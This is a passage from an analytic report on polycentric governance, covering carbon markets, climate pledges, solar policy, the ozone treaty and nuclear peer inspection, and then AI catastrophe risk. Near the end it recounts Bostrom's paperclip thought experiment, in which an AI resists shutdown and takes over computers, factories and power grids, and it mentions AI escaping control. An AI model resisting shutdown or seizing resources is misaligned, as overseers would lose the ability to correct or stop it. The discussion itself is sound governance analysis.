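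By 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories in the EU's emissions trading system were about half their 2005 level. Cheaper renewable energy and slow growth account for part of this, as in the United States, but estimates of the market's own effect agree more closely than the American ones do. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin calculated in 2020 that the market had prevented about 1.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside the system with similar ones outside it. They found that those inside cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, with no sign that they had shifted production elsewhere.

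But many manufacturers had received most of their allowances free, which gave them little reason to relocate. The EU is now phasing out free allowances in several industries and, since January 2026, has made importers of goods such as steel and cement liable for the carbon emitted in making them. An importer owes less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, so foreign governments have a reason to introduce one and keep the money.

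Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined the EU's carbon market in 2008, and Switzerland linked its own in 2020. Britain left at the start of 2021 but set up a similar market, and in 2025 it agreed to work towards linking the two. Europe's experience supports nested institutions more than loose polycentricity, because the market improved when national governments gave up control of the cap, and its rules are enforced by a court and heavy fines.

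### Did cities and companies keep their pledges?

C40 grew out of a meeting of 18 large cities in London in 2005 and is now a network of nearly 100 cities that share plans and methods. In 2019 C40 announced that emissions had peaked in 30 of its members and had since fallen by an average of 22 per cent. That average leaves out members whose emissions had not peaked, so it does not represent the whole network. The figures also do not show how much C40 contributed to the decline, since cities with ambitious mayors may be more likely to join.

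Broader studies show mixed results. In 2020, Angel Hsu and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the more than 1,000 European cities they examined were on track to meet their targets for that year. A Brookings Institution study from the same year found that fewer than half of the 100 largest US cities had both an emissions target and an emissions inventory. About two-thirds of the cities whose progress the researchers could assess were behind schedule. European cities had more help because national and EU policies were also making their electricity cleaner.

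The inventories can be wrong. In 2021 Kevin Gurney and colleagues compared the emissions published by 48 American cities with independent estimates based on fuel use, traffic and other data. On average, the cities had understated their emissions by 18 per cent, although some had overstated them. Residents have no way to check their city's emissions as directly as farmers in Valencia could check a neighbour's water use by seeing how long a gate stayed open.

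Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 61 per cent reported meeting their targets, 9 per cent reported failing, and 31 per cent stopped mentioning them. The media covered only three of the failures. Companies therefore risked little by missing a target, and even less by quietly dropping it. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, which probably helped some of the firms meet their targets.

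Some of the emissions cuts that companies report come mainly from accounting. Companies can buy certificates from existing wind or solar farms and count their electricity as clean, even if nobody builds a new farm as a result. Anders Bjørn and colleagues studied 115 companies that had adopted targets based on climate science. By the companies' own figures, emissions from the energy they bought fell by 31 per cent between 2015 and 2019. When the certificates are not counted, those emissions fell by about 10 per cent.

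### The collapse of the bankers' alliance

Banks made the most ambitious collective promise. The UN convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks, and it grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050 and to publish interim targets for the most polluting industries. If enough banks had refused to lend to new coal mines, the alliance could have reduced emissions in countries whose governments had no such policy.

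Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez tested this in 2024 with detailed lending records. They found that members had not cut lending to the industries they had targeted any more than other banks had, and had not increased their financing of renewable energy. They also found no signs that borrowers were changing their behaviour under pressure from members.

The alliance then broke up under political pressure. In 2022, nineteen American state attorneys general opened an investigation into six large banks over their membership. All six left between December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, and Canada's largest banks followed within weeks. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with the 1.5°C goal. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and in October the members voted to close the alliance.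 An alliance of insurers had already disbanded in 2024 after similar pressure from attorneys general.

Ostrom's principles help explain why the collapse was so fast. Villagers can keep their own rules only if outside governments let them, and some officials thought the banks' agreement might be illegal. The agreement also had no penalty for a bank that broke its promise, and once the largest lenders had left, the remaining members had less reason to turn away business that a former member could take.

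### Who made solar power cheap?

The best evidence in Ostrom's favour comes from solar power. Electricity from large new solar farms cost 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The price of panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number made has doubled, so early buyers made panels cheaper for later ones.

In the 1990s Aachen and several other German towns arranged for owners of solar panels to receive enough for their electricity to cover the cost of the panels. The national parliament adopted the idea in 2000, guaranteeing about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years and spreading the cost across electricity customers. Demand rose sharply, and Chinese manufacturers built factories to meet it. When European governments reduced their subsidies, China began subsidising solar farms at home. In *How Solar Energy Became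 Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet concludes that no single country made solar power cheap. American laboratories, Japanese and German subsidies, Australian research and Chinese factories all contributed.

The cost of solar panels fell by about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that public policies that expanded the market accounted for around 60 per cent of the decline.

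This can fairly be called industrial policy. Most of the money came from national governments and their electricity customers, and several governments wanted factories and jobs at least as much as lower emissions. By 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of panel manufacturing. The governments also had trade disputes over the results, and the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese panels in 2012.

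Nobody planned the overall effect, and none of these governments waited for a treaty. They acted independently, and an idea that worked in Aachen spread to Berlin and then influenced other countries. This fits much of the definition of polycentric governance, although the governments adjusted to one another mainly through prices in a shared market rather than through agreements. It is good evidence that a few places can start a change that affects every country's options. It is weaker evidence for what small units can achieve, because towns could show that the payments worked but could not have created a market large enough to transform the industry.

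Cheap solar panels also avoid the free-rider problem, because once solar power costs less than coal power, even governments that don't care about the climate want it. A restriction that only imposes burdens would not spread this way. But cheap solar power does not stop anyone from burning coal. Clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose.

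### The ozone treaty and the hidden factories

A binding treaty worked better for the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases, and every UN member state eventually joined. Besides its trade restrictions, the treaty has had a fund since 1991, which richer countries have used to spend billions of dollars helping poorer ones switch to substitutes. The task was also easier than replacing fossil fuels, because a small number of companies made most CFCs and could sell the alternatives.

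The Montreal Protocol ended legal production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012 and suspected new production in eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

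Scientists and campaigners outside the treaty's own reporting system had caught a violation that did not appear in official figures. This is a strong example of polycentric monitoring, but it worked alongside a treaty with clear rules and a government able to close the factories. The first public report also came about six years after emissions began to rise. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, and the offenders had no way to hide the gas once it was in the air.

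### What the counterfactual would have to show

The newspaper Dawn reports that the world was heading for around 4°C of warming in 2015. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that projections based on current policies have since fallen by about 1°C. Supporters of the Paris approach can cite that fall, while critics can point out that emissions are still near their highest level ever. Neither figure shows whether the approach has worked, because a lower projection may reflect policy, cheaper technology or a mistake in the earlier forecast. UNEP notes, for instance, that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

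One way to judge climate action is to compare emissions with what they would have been without it. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser estimated in 2020 that national climate laws had lowered global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tons, more than the United States emitted that year. If they are right, decentralised action has achieved a great deal, though mostly through national governments rather than cities or companies.

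Adding up the emissions cuts made at different levels is also misleading, because they overlap. If a city halves its emissions in a country that has promised a 40 per cent cut, the city may only make the national promise easier to keep. Under a fixed cap on emissions, a town that closes its coal plant frees allowances for a plant elsewhere to use, unless somebody cancels them. To credit the city with an additional cut, a researcher would need to know that the country's total emissions fell further because of what the city did.

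Ostrom also predicted that governments would learn from one another's experiments. In 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted between 1998 and 2022, and found only 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply after governments acted. Most of these cases involved a combination of policies. So experiments do show what works, but few produce large cuts, and other governments still have to copy the successes.

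Blaming the polycentric approach requires comparing its results with those of the global agreement that governments might have reached if they had not turned to voluntary pledges. Wiener feared that local action would obstruct such an agreement. This would count against Ostrom if he could show that governments had been close to one, but Canada's exit from Kyoto and the repeated American exits from Paris suggest that they were not. Still, nobody can observe what governments would have signed under greater pressure, and a few large emitters might have reached a binding agreement without the rest.

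Slow learning adds to warming when it delays emissions cuts. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

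## Nuclear power companies that inspect one another

A reactor core can melt within hours, which leaves far less time to correct mistakes than the decades climate policy has had. American nuclear power companies have policed one another's safety since 1979, when an accident at one plant threatened the whole industry's future.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open on a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The building around the reactor contained almost all the radiation, which made the accident a near miss, meaning a failure that could have been catastrophic but did limited damage and left people able to learn from it.

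The industry had already failed to learn from a less serious incident in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there stopped the leak in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged his managers to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Suppose a company owns two of 100 equally risky reactors, and an accident at any one of them would close them all. Then 98 per cent of the company's risk of closure comes from reactors it does not control, so it has good reason to pay for inspections of other companies' plants and to accept inspections of its own in return.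 In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees called the resulting system "communitarian regulation" and judged it surprisingly effective.

Shared liability had not been enough to make the companies inspect one another. Since 1975, federal law had required all reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any plant. But they would have to pay only afterwards, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, and they did not start policing one another until an accident had happened.

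### Inspectors on loan from other plants

By the end of 1979 the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. In an account the NRC published in 2026, INPO says it has 22 members and a staff of about 375. Around a third of its technical staff are on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

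Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. The largest teams have 18 to 25 people, who watch crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules. The plant gets a score from 1 (best) to 5, and the inspectors present their findings to the company's chief executive in person.

The public never sees the scores, but Rees described annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company had done. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory, and that the heads of weak plants had to tell the others what they were doing to improve.

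Bad scores can also raise a company's insurance premiums. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies jointly own. A company has to belong to INPO to buy a policy.

INPO also tries to keep warnings from being lost, as one was in 1977. Members report faults to a shared database, the most urgent within six working days. INPO analyses the reports, and members must act on the recommendations in its most serious bulletins.

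A plant that does badly gets more visits and has to follow a recovery plan. If that fails, INPO can take the problem to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend the company's membership. INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The fullest record of INPO using these powers is a letter from its president, Zack Pate, to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

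In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom, the company's plant in Pennsylvania, and managers unwilling to confront poor work. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. The company's executives were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive and then met him privately. The NRC was also pressing the company, and in June 1986 fined it $200,000 for operators' errors. INPO inspected the plant again in October 1986, saw some improvement and gave it a 4.

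On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. They had been doing so for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so the habit was probably forming around the time INPO raised the score. The inspectors hadn't discovered it. The NRC learned of it from engineers the company had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to the company's managers, without success. In later interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

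In August 1987 INPO bypassed the chief executive, and Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would not last because headquarters had not changed. In September INPO returned the plant's rating to 5. When inspectors presented more bad findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

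Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that people at the plant had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, all of whom could make the company's position worse.

Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which cites Rees, says INPO forced out the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. But Pate's letter shows he openly asked the company to pass the information on. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had cost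 the company about $250 million by then.

Neither INPO nor the NRC would have corrected the weak management on its own. INPO had correctly identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, and it eventually helped to remove the people responsible. But the company resisted until the NRC closed its plant, and the NRC acted only because outside engineers spoke up.

### Did peer inspection make reactors safer?

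An unplanned automatic shutdown, which engineers call a scram, is a sign that something has gone wrong. The typical American reactor had about seven a year in 1980, about one a year in the early 1990s and usually none by 2000. Plants also spent far more time running, and their output rose from 56 per cent of the maximum possible in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. INPO puts the median plant above 93 per cent at the end of 2024, although scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

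It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO reduced unexpected shutdowns and raised output. But a model can only show that INPO could have had this effect. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning in the same years. Companies also had a commercial motive, since even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors increased their output by about 10 per cent when states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few large companies bought up the plants. That explains part of the later improvement, but not the fall in scrams during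 the 1980s.

The United States has not had a meltdown since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. If each reactor had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the country would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of going this long without one. The true risk is therefore probably lower. But we cannot tell from the record whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and that sort of difference matters most for a rare catastrophe.

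INPO's inspections have failed to prevent at least one serious near miss. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had sent the unheeded warning in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the coolant. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed the damage. The industry was able to learn from the case without an accident only because the lining held. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

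### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the world association

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and contaminated large parts of Europe. Soviet officials had learned of dangerous features in this type of reactor from an accident near Leningrad in 1975, but had not properly warned Chernobyl's operators. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators, from both sides of the Cold War, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It has a head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre.

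WANO copied INPO's inspections but had much less power. It reviewed plants about every six years, did not grade them, and assessed how staff ran a reactor rather than its design. It also had no international equivalent of the NRC to back it up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, publishes safety standards but cannot close a plant, so WANO depended on national regulators, some of which were weak.

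Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had defences against waves of about 6 metres. The company ordered more studies. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. About 100,000 people had to relocate long term, according to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*.

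Japanese reactors had some of the lowest scram rates in the world before the Fukushima disaster. A plant can run smoothly for decades and still be unprepared for an event that has never happened there, so the improvement in American scram rates is only indirect evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

That April, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to the running of reactors but not to their design. Safety reviews often assumed that only one reactor on a site would fail at a time. Peer inspection is poorly suited to finding such errors, because inspectors who compare a plant with its peers will not notice a mistake that all the plants share.

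In October 2011 WANO's members voted unanimously for reform. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) reports that they agreed to reviews every four years, sanctions for members that did not comply, and more work on limiting the damage after an accident. They also decided to introduce grades and to review company headquarters. WANO had 170 staff in 2011 and planned for nearly 400, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But it still left design mostly to others, including changes like the higher sea wall that Fukushima lacked. WANO looks at general information about a plant's design but does not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

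### How the two associations compare with a village commons

INPO fits Ostrom's eight principles well, and WANO fitted them less well before Fukushima.

| Principle | INPO | WANO before 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | All US operators belong | Operators worldwide belong |
| Rules that fit | Standards written with the industry; weak plants get more attention | Common standards for very different plants and countries |
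| Collective choice | Chief executives of members sit on the board | Members vote at general meetings |
| Monitoring | Visits about every two years, partly by members' own staff | Reviews about every six years |
| Graduated sanctions | Extra visits, higher premiums, approaches to the board, suspension | Little beyond persuasion |
| Conflict resolution | Talks between chief executives, then INPO's board | Talks, with no strong final step |
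| Recognition | A formal agreement with the NRC, which uses INPO's data | Varied by country |
| Nested institutions | Works alongside a federal regulator and within WANO | Regional centres, but no world regulator above them |

Graduated sanctions need more care in nuclear power than in a village. In Hirano, a light penalty for cutting poles early left the forest standing and the villagers on good terms. Peach Bottom stayed open for 27 months after INPO first warned its owners that standards were slipping, and a serious accident in that time could have ruined the whole industry. Starting with mild sanctions is safe only if somebody can stop the activity quickly if those sanctions fail.

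### Secrecy and dependence on members

People living near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not have known that INPO had given the plant its worst score. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the NRC for its copies of INPO reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. INPO argues that workers would stop speaking frankly if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. It accepts a duty to make sure the NRC hears of any violation of federal rules that a company has not reported.

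This is a good reason to keep what individual workers say confidential, but a weaker reason to hide a plant's overall score. Hiding the scores keeps outside researchers from testing whether low ones predict accidents. A shared reputation can also tempt companies to hide bad news. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to come out in court. The two sides settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear companies, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

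Critics also point out that INPO gets its money, its board and many of its inspectors from the companies it inspects. It can still be tough on one of them, as it was with Peach Bottom, because all the others gain when the worst plant improves. But the companies have less reason to raise the industry's standard when doing so would cost them all money. European regulators began requiring filters on reactor vents after Three Mile Island, to catch radioactive material if operators had to release gas in an emergency. The American industry considered them too expensive. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for some reactors, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million each, but the commissioners did not require them.

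### Why it worked, and who might not join

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that offshore drillers set up a body like INPO. The commission thought that oil companies, like nuclear utilities, had a shared interest in safety because an industry's reputation may depend on its worst performer. But it also saw differences between the industries, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. There were then only 26 nuclear utilities, with reactors on 66 sites, so their chief executives could meet in one room and know who was letting the others down. Oil companies did set up a safety centre, but inside their lobbying organisation. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* still called for an independent one.

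The nuclear companies also had little reason to race. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies that could recover their costs from customers, so a company that stopped to fix a problem did not lose its market to a rival. INPO has survived since some states introduced competition, but these companies compete to sell electricity from existing plants. They do not gain from being first with a new kind of reactor in the way that AI companies can from being first with a new model.

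They had also just seen an accident that destroyed a reactor without killing anyone, which made the danger hard to deny but left the industry able to survive and reform itself. They also feared that the NRC would step in if they did not police themselves. Neil Gunningham and Rees argued in 1997 that a lasting threat of tougher regulation was crucial to sustaining the system. Chemical companies had a similar motive after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and launched a programme called Responsible Care, but it had no real penalties. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its American members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members.

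Several of these conditions are now weakening. Camacho reports that dozens of organisations want to bring new types of reactor into use in the United States, and that most have never built one. Nine companies joined a federal programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. Only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. Small reactors like Aalo's differ from the large ones for which INPO wrote its standards, but an accident at a newcomer's plant could still turn the public against every other plant.

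The NRC plans to inspect plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, worked at INPO for more than a year on loan from a power company, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. He justifies the plan partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, and says INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But if Gunningham and Rees are right, companies submit to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, and a weaker NRC would give them less reason to do so.

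## Sudden and gradual AI risks, and what each demands of institutions

American nuclear companies began inspecting one another after an accident that destroyed a reactor but killed nobody. Whether AI developers would get a similar warning depends on how an AI catastrophe would unfold, and people who fear one disagree about that.

### One decisive event or many smaller ones

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could pose one. A decisive risk comes from a single abrupt event, while an accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society over time until something triggers a collapse.

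Her decisive scenario is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003. Somebody gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI is not hostile to people, but they might switch it off, and their bodies contain material it could use. It takes over computers, which make it more capable, and then factories and power grids, becoming harder to stop with each gain.

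Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into homes through badly secured appliances. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the damage done before the cyberattack, society might have recovered from the same blackout.

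Decisive risks are sudden. Accumulative risks are gradual for most of their course, but they can also end in a sudden collapse. People can learn from the disruptions that come before the collapse, but a government that waits for the collapse itself will act too late.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. Her claim that smaller harms can combine is therefore better supported than her claim that they could end civilisation.

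She thinks decisive risks call for central control, much like that of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict development rules and a joint emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, which amounts to nested institutions with a strong top layer.

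A sudden AI risk could require central control and still be difficult to control, if Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020) are right. *Governing Complexity* distinguishes complicated problems from complex ones. Experts can take apart something complicated, such as a jet engine, understand it and predict what it will do. A complex problem arises from the way many things react to one another, so experts cannot solve it one part at a time. Kreienkamp and Pegram credit top-down rules with successes such as the Montreal Protocol, where governments could isolate the problem, but they count runaway artificial general intelligence among the complex risks.

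### Ostrom's principles without a second chance

Paul Stern, who had worked with Ostrom on global commons, asked in *Design principles for global commons* (2011) how far her principles apply to global resources and to the hazards of new technologies. He identified six features that the local commons she studied tend to share and global ones lack. The table summarises his comparison and extends it to advanced AI in the last column.

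| Feature | Local commons | Global commons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forest or watershed | The planet | Development in a few countries, possible harm everywhere |
| Number of people involved | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions | A few leading developers, very many users |
| Source of the harm | People deliberately take the resource | A side effect that people barely notice | Accidents, misuse and side effects |
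| Who bears the costs | Mostly the users | Largely other people, including future generations | Developers along with everyone else |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | Similar in some companies, but divided between rival states |
| Learning from experience | Practical | Limited | Practical after small failures, impossible after an irreversible one |

The leading AI developers are few enough to meet and monitor one another, so in that respect governing AI is more like governing a village commons than governing the climate. A catastrophe would also harm the developers themselves, as a flood would harm the owners of Hirshleifer's sea wall. But most of the people at risk are not represented at the developers' meetings.

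Stern dropped only one of Ostrom's principles, clear boundaries, because nobody can put boundaries around the atmosphere. He thought rules that fit local conditions would "possibly" carry over. He kept the other six but changed several. Ostrom's principle that most users help make the rules is impossible to follow with billions of people, so he would involve the range of groups with an interest in the outcome. He would make monitors independent of the largest users, who know most about their own conduct but have a reason to underreport it.

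His most important change concerns recognition. Ostrom wanted outside governments to leave local users free to make their own rules. Stern warned that a local government or company can often push the costs of its choices onto others, so higher authorities may have to restrict its freedom in some ways while supporting it in others. He then added four principles:

1. Invest in science, so that people know what to monitor.
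2. Combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion.
3. Plan for institutions to adapt and change.
4. Use several types of institution.

He judged that the same revised list applies to limiting technological risks. But dropping boundaries from it makes less sense for AI than for the climate, because a regulator could at least list the companies able to train the most advanced models.

The ability to learn from experience is the feature that matters most for sudden risks. Stern thought people cannot rely on it in global commons, partly because change is rapid and there is only one planet, as Ostrom and colleagues had pointed out in 1999. He added that the systems are hard to understand and that there is "no second chance" because some damage is permanent on human timescales. Extinct species do not come back, for example, and carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand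 years.

Size alone does not prevent learning. David Rozas and colleagues, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, used Stern's framework in 2021 to study huge online projects such as Wikipedia. They set aside his doubts about learning because such projects clearly do learn. An editor can restore a vandalised page in seconds. Much AI software can be corrected too, since a company can withdraw a faulty model and release a better one. The limit on learning applies only to failures that nobody can reverse, such as an AI system permanently escaping control or the release of a pathogen designed with AI.

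The speed of change is a separate difficulty. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, acknowledged that local institutions that had lasted for centuries "often fail when rapid change occurs". They recommended layered institutions that duplicate some of one another's work, so that one can catch what another misses. Such duplication can make people safer or put them in more danger, depending on the circumstances.

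### Many developers and many reviewers

Suppose ten companies develop advanced AI, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of an accident that nobody can reverse. The chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 per cent a year. Over ten years it rises to 63 per cent. With only one company at the same yearly risk, the ten-year chance would be 9.6 per cent.

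This apparently strong case for a single developer assumes that a monopoly would keep its yearly risk at 1 per cent, which it might not. Without rivals, it could become more careful because it would not be racing, or less careful because no competitor would expose its mistakes. If its yearly risk rose to 9.6 per cent, it would be as dangerous as the ten companies together.

The example also assumes that the companies' accidents are independent. If all ten used the same method, and a hidden flaw in it would cause accidents at either all of them or none, ten companies would pose no more risk than one.

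Suppose three reviewers check each project, and any one of them can stop it. Each misses a danger 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they rely on the same evidence, such as a test that the developer designed, they may all make the same mistake, and all three could miss the danger up to 20 per cent of the time. Something similar happened at Davis-Besse, where neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's noticed the corroded reactor lid.

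The next table combines the two examples, under the assumption that reviewers have a chance to spot and stop the danger behind every accident.

| Arrangement | Chance of an irreversible accident in ten years |
|---|---|
| Ten developers without reviewers | 63% |
| One developer without reviewers | 9.6% |
| Ten developers, each with three independent reviewers | 0.8% |
| Ten developers, each with three reviewers who rely on the same evidence | Up to 18% |
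| Nine developers with three independent reviewers each, and one without any | 10% |

Adding centres of decision therefore makes people safer if any one of them can block a dangerous project, but less safe if any one can go ahead with it alone. In this example, ten well-reviewed developers are safer than one unchecked developer, but if one of the ten avoids review, almost all of the risk returns, however careful the other nine are. Because of this weakest-link problem, voluntary review protects people much less than review that no developer can refuse.

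Reviewers also reject safe projects by mistake. If each of the three does this 10 per cent of the time, together they will stop 27 per cent of safe projects. That may be acceptable when the aim is to prevent an irreversible disaster, but it is harder to justify for a bug that a company could fix the next day. Multiple vetoes therefore suit a narrow set of dangerous projects better than they suit AI in general.

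### Bostrom's case for global enforcement

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a global authority in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made them at home by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Threats of punishment would not deter those who were willing to die. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) compares the growing power that technology in general gives individuals to cause calamities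 with the step from a knife to a gun.

In Bostrom's view, three features of the present world would make such an invention disastrous. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve problems that require every state to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that some would do terrible things if they could.

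Some of the dangers Bostrom described would require policing that could stop almost every offender in advance, and global governance that could make every state carry it out. A single state that refused could become a haven for people making the weapon. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software detects suspicious behaviour. Bostrom recognised that such a system could support a tyranny. He argued that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to develop stronger policing and global governance, but that people would have to weigh this reason against the dangers of both.

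The argument is conditional, and nobody has shown that AI is a black ball in this sense. At present, training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are much easier to watch than eight billion people. But a finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can run on far less equipment. If a dangerous model spread, controlling its original developers would no longer be enough.

Bostrom's argument supports a global authority when a single actor anywhere could cause the disaster and no later defence would work. Even then, it supports authority only over the dangerous activity, not over schools, taxes or anything else a world government might control.

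### How well-meaning developers can cause a disaster

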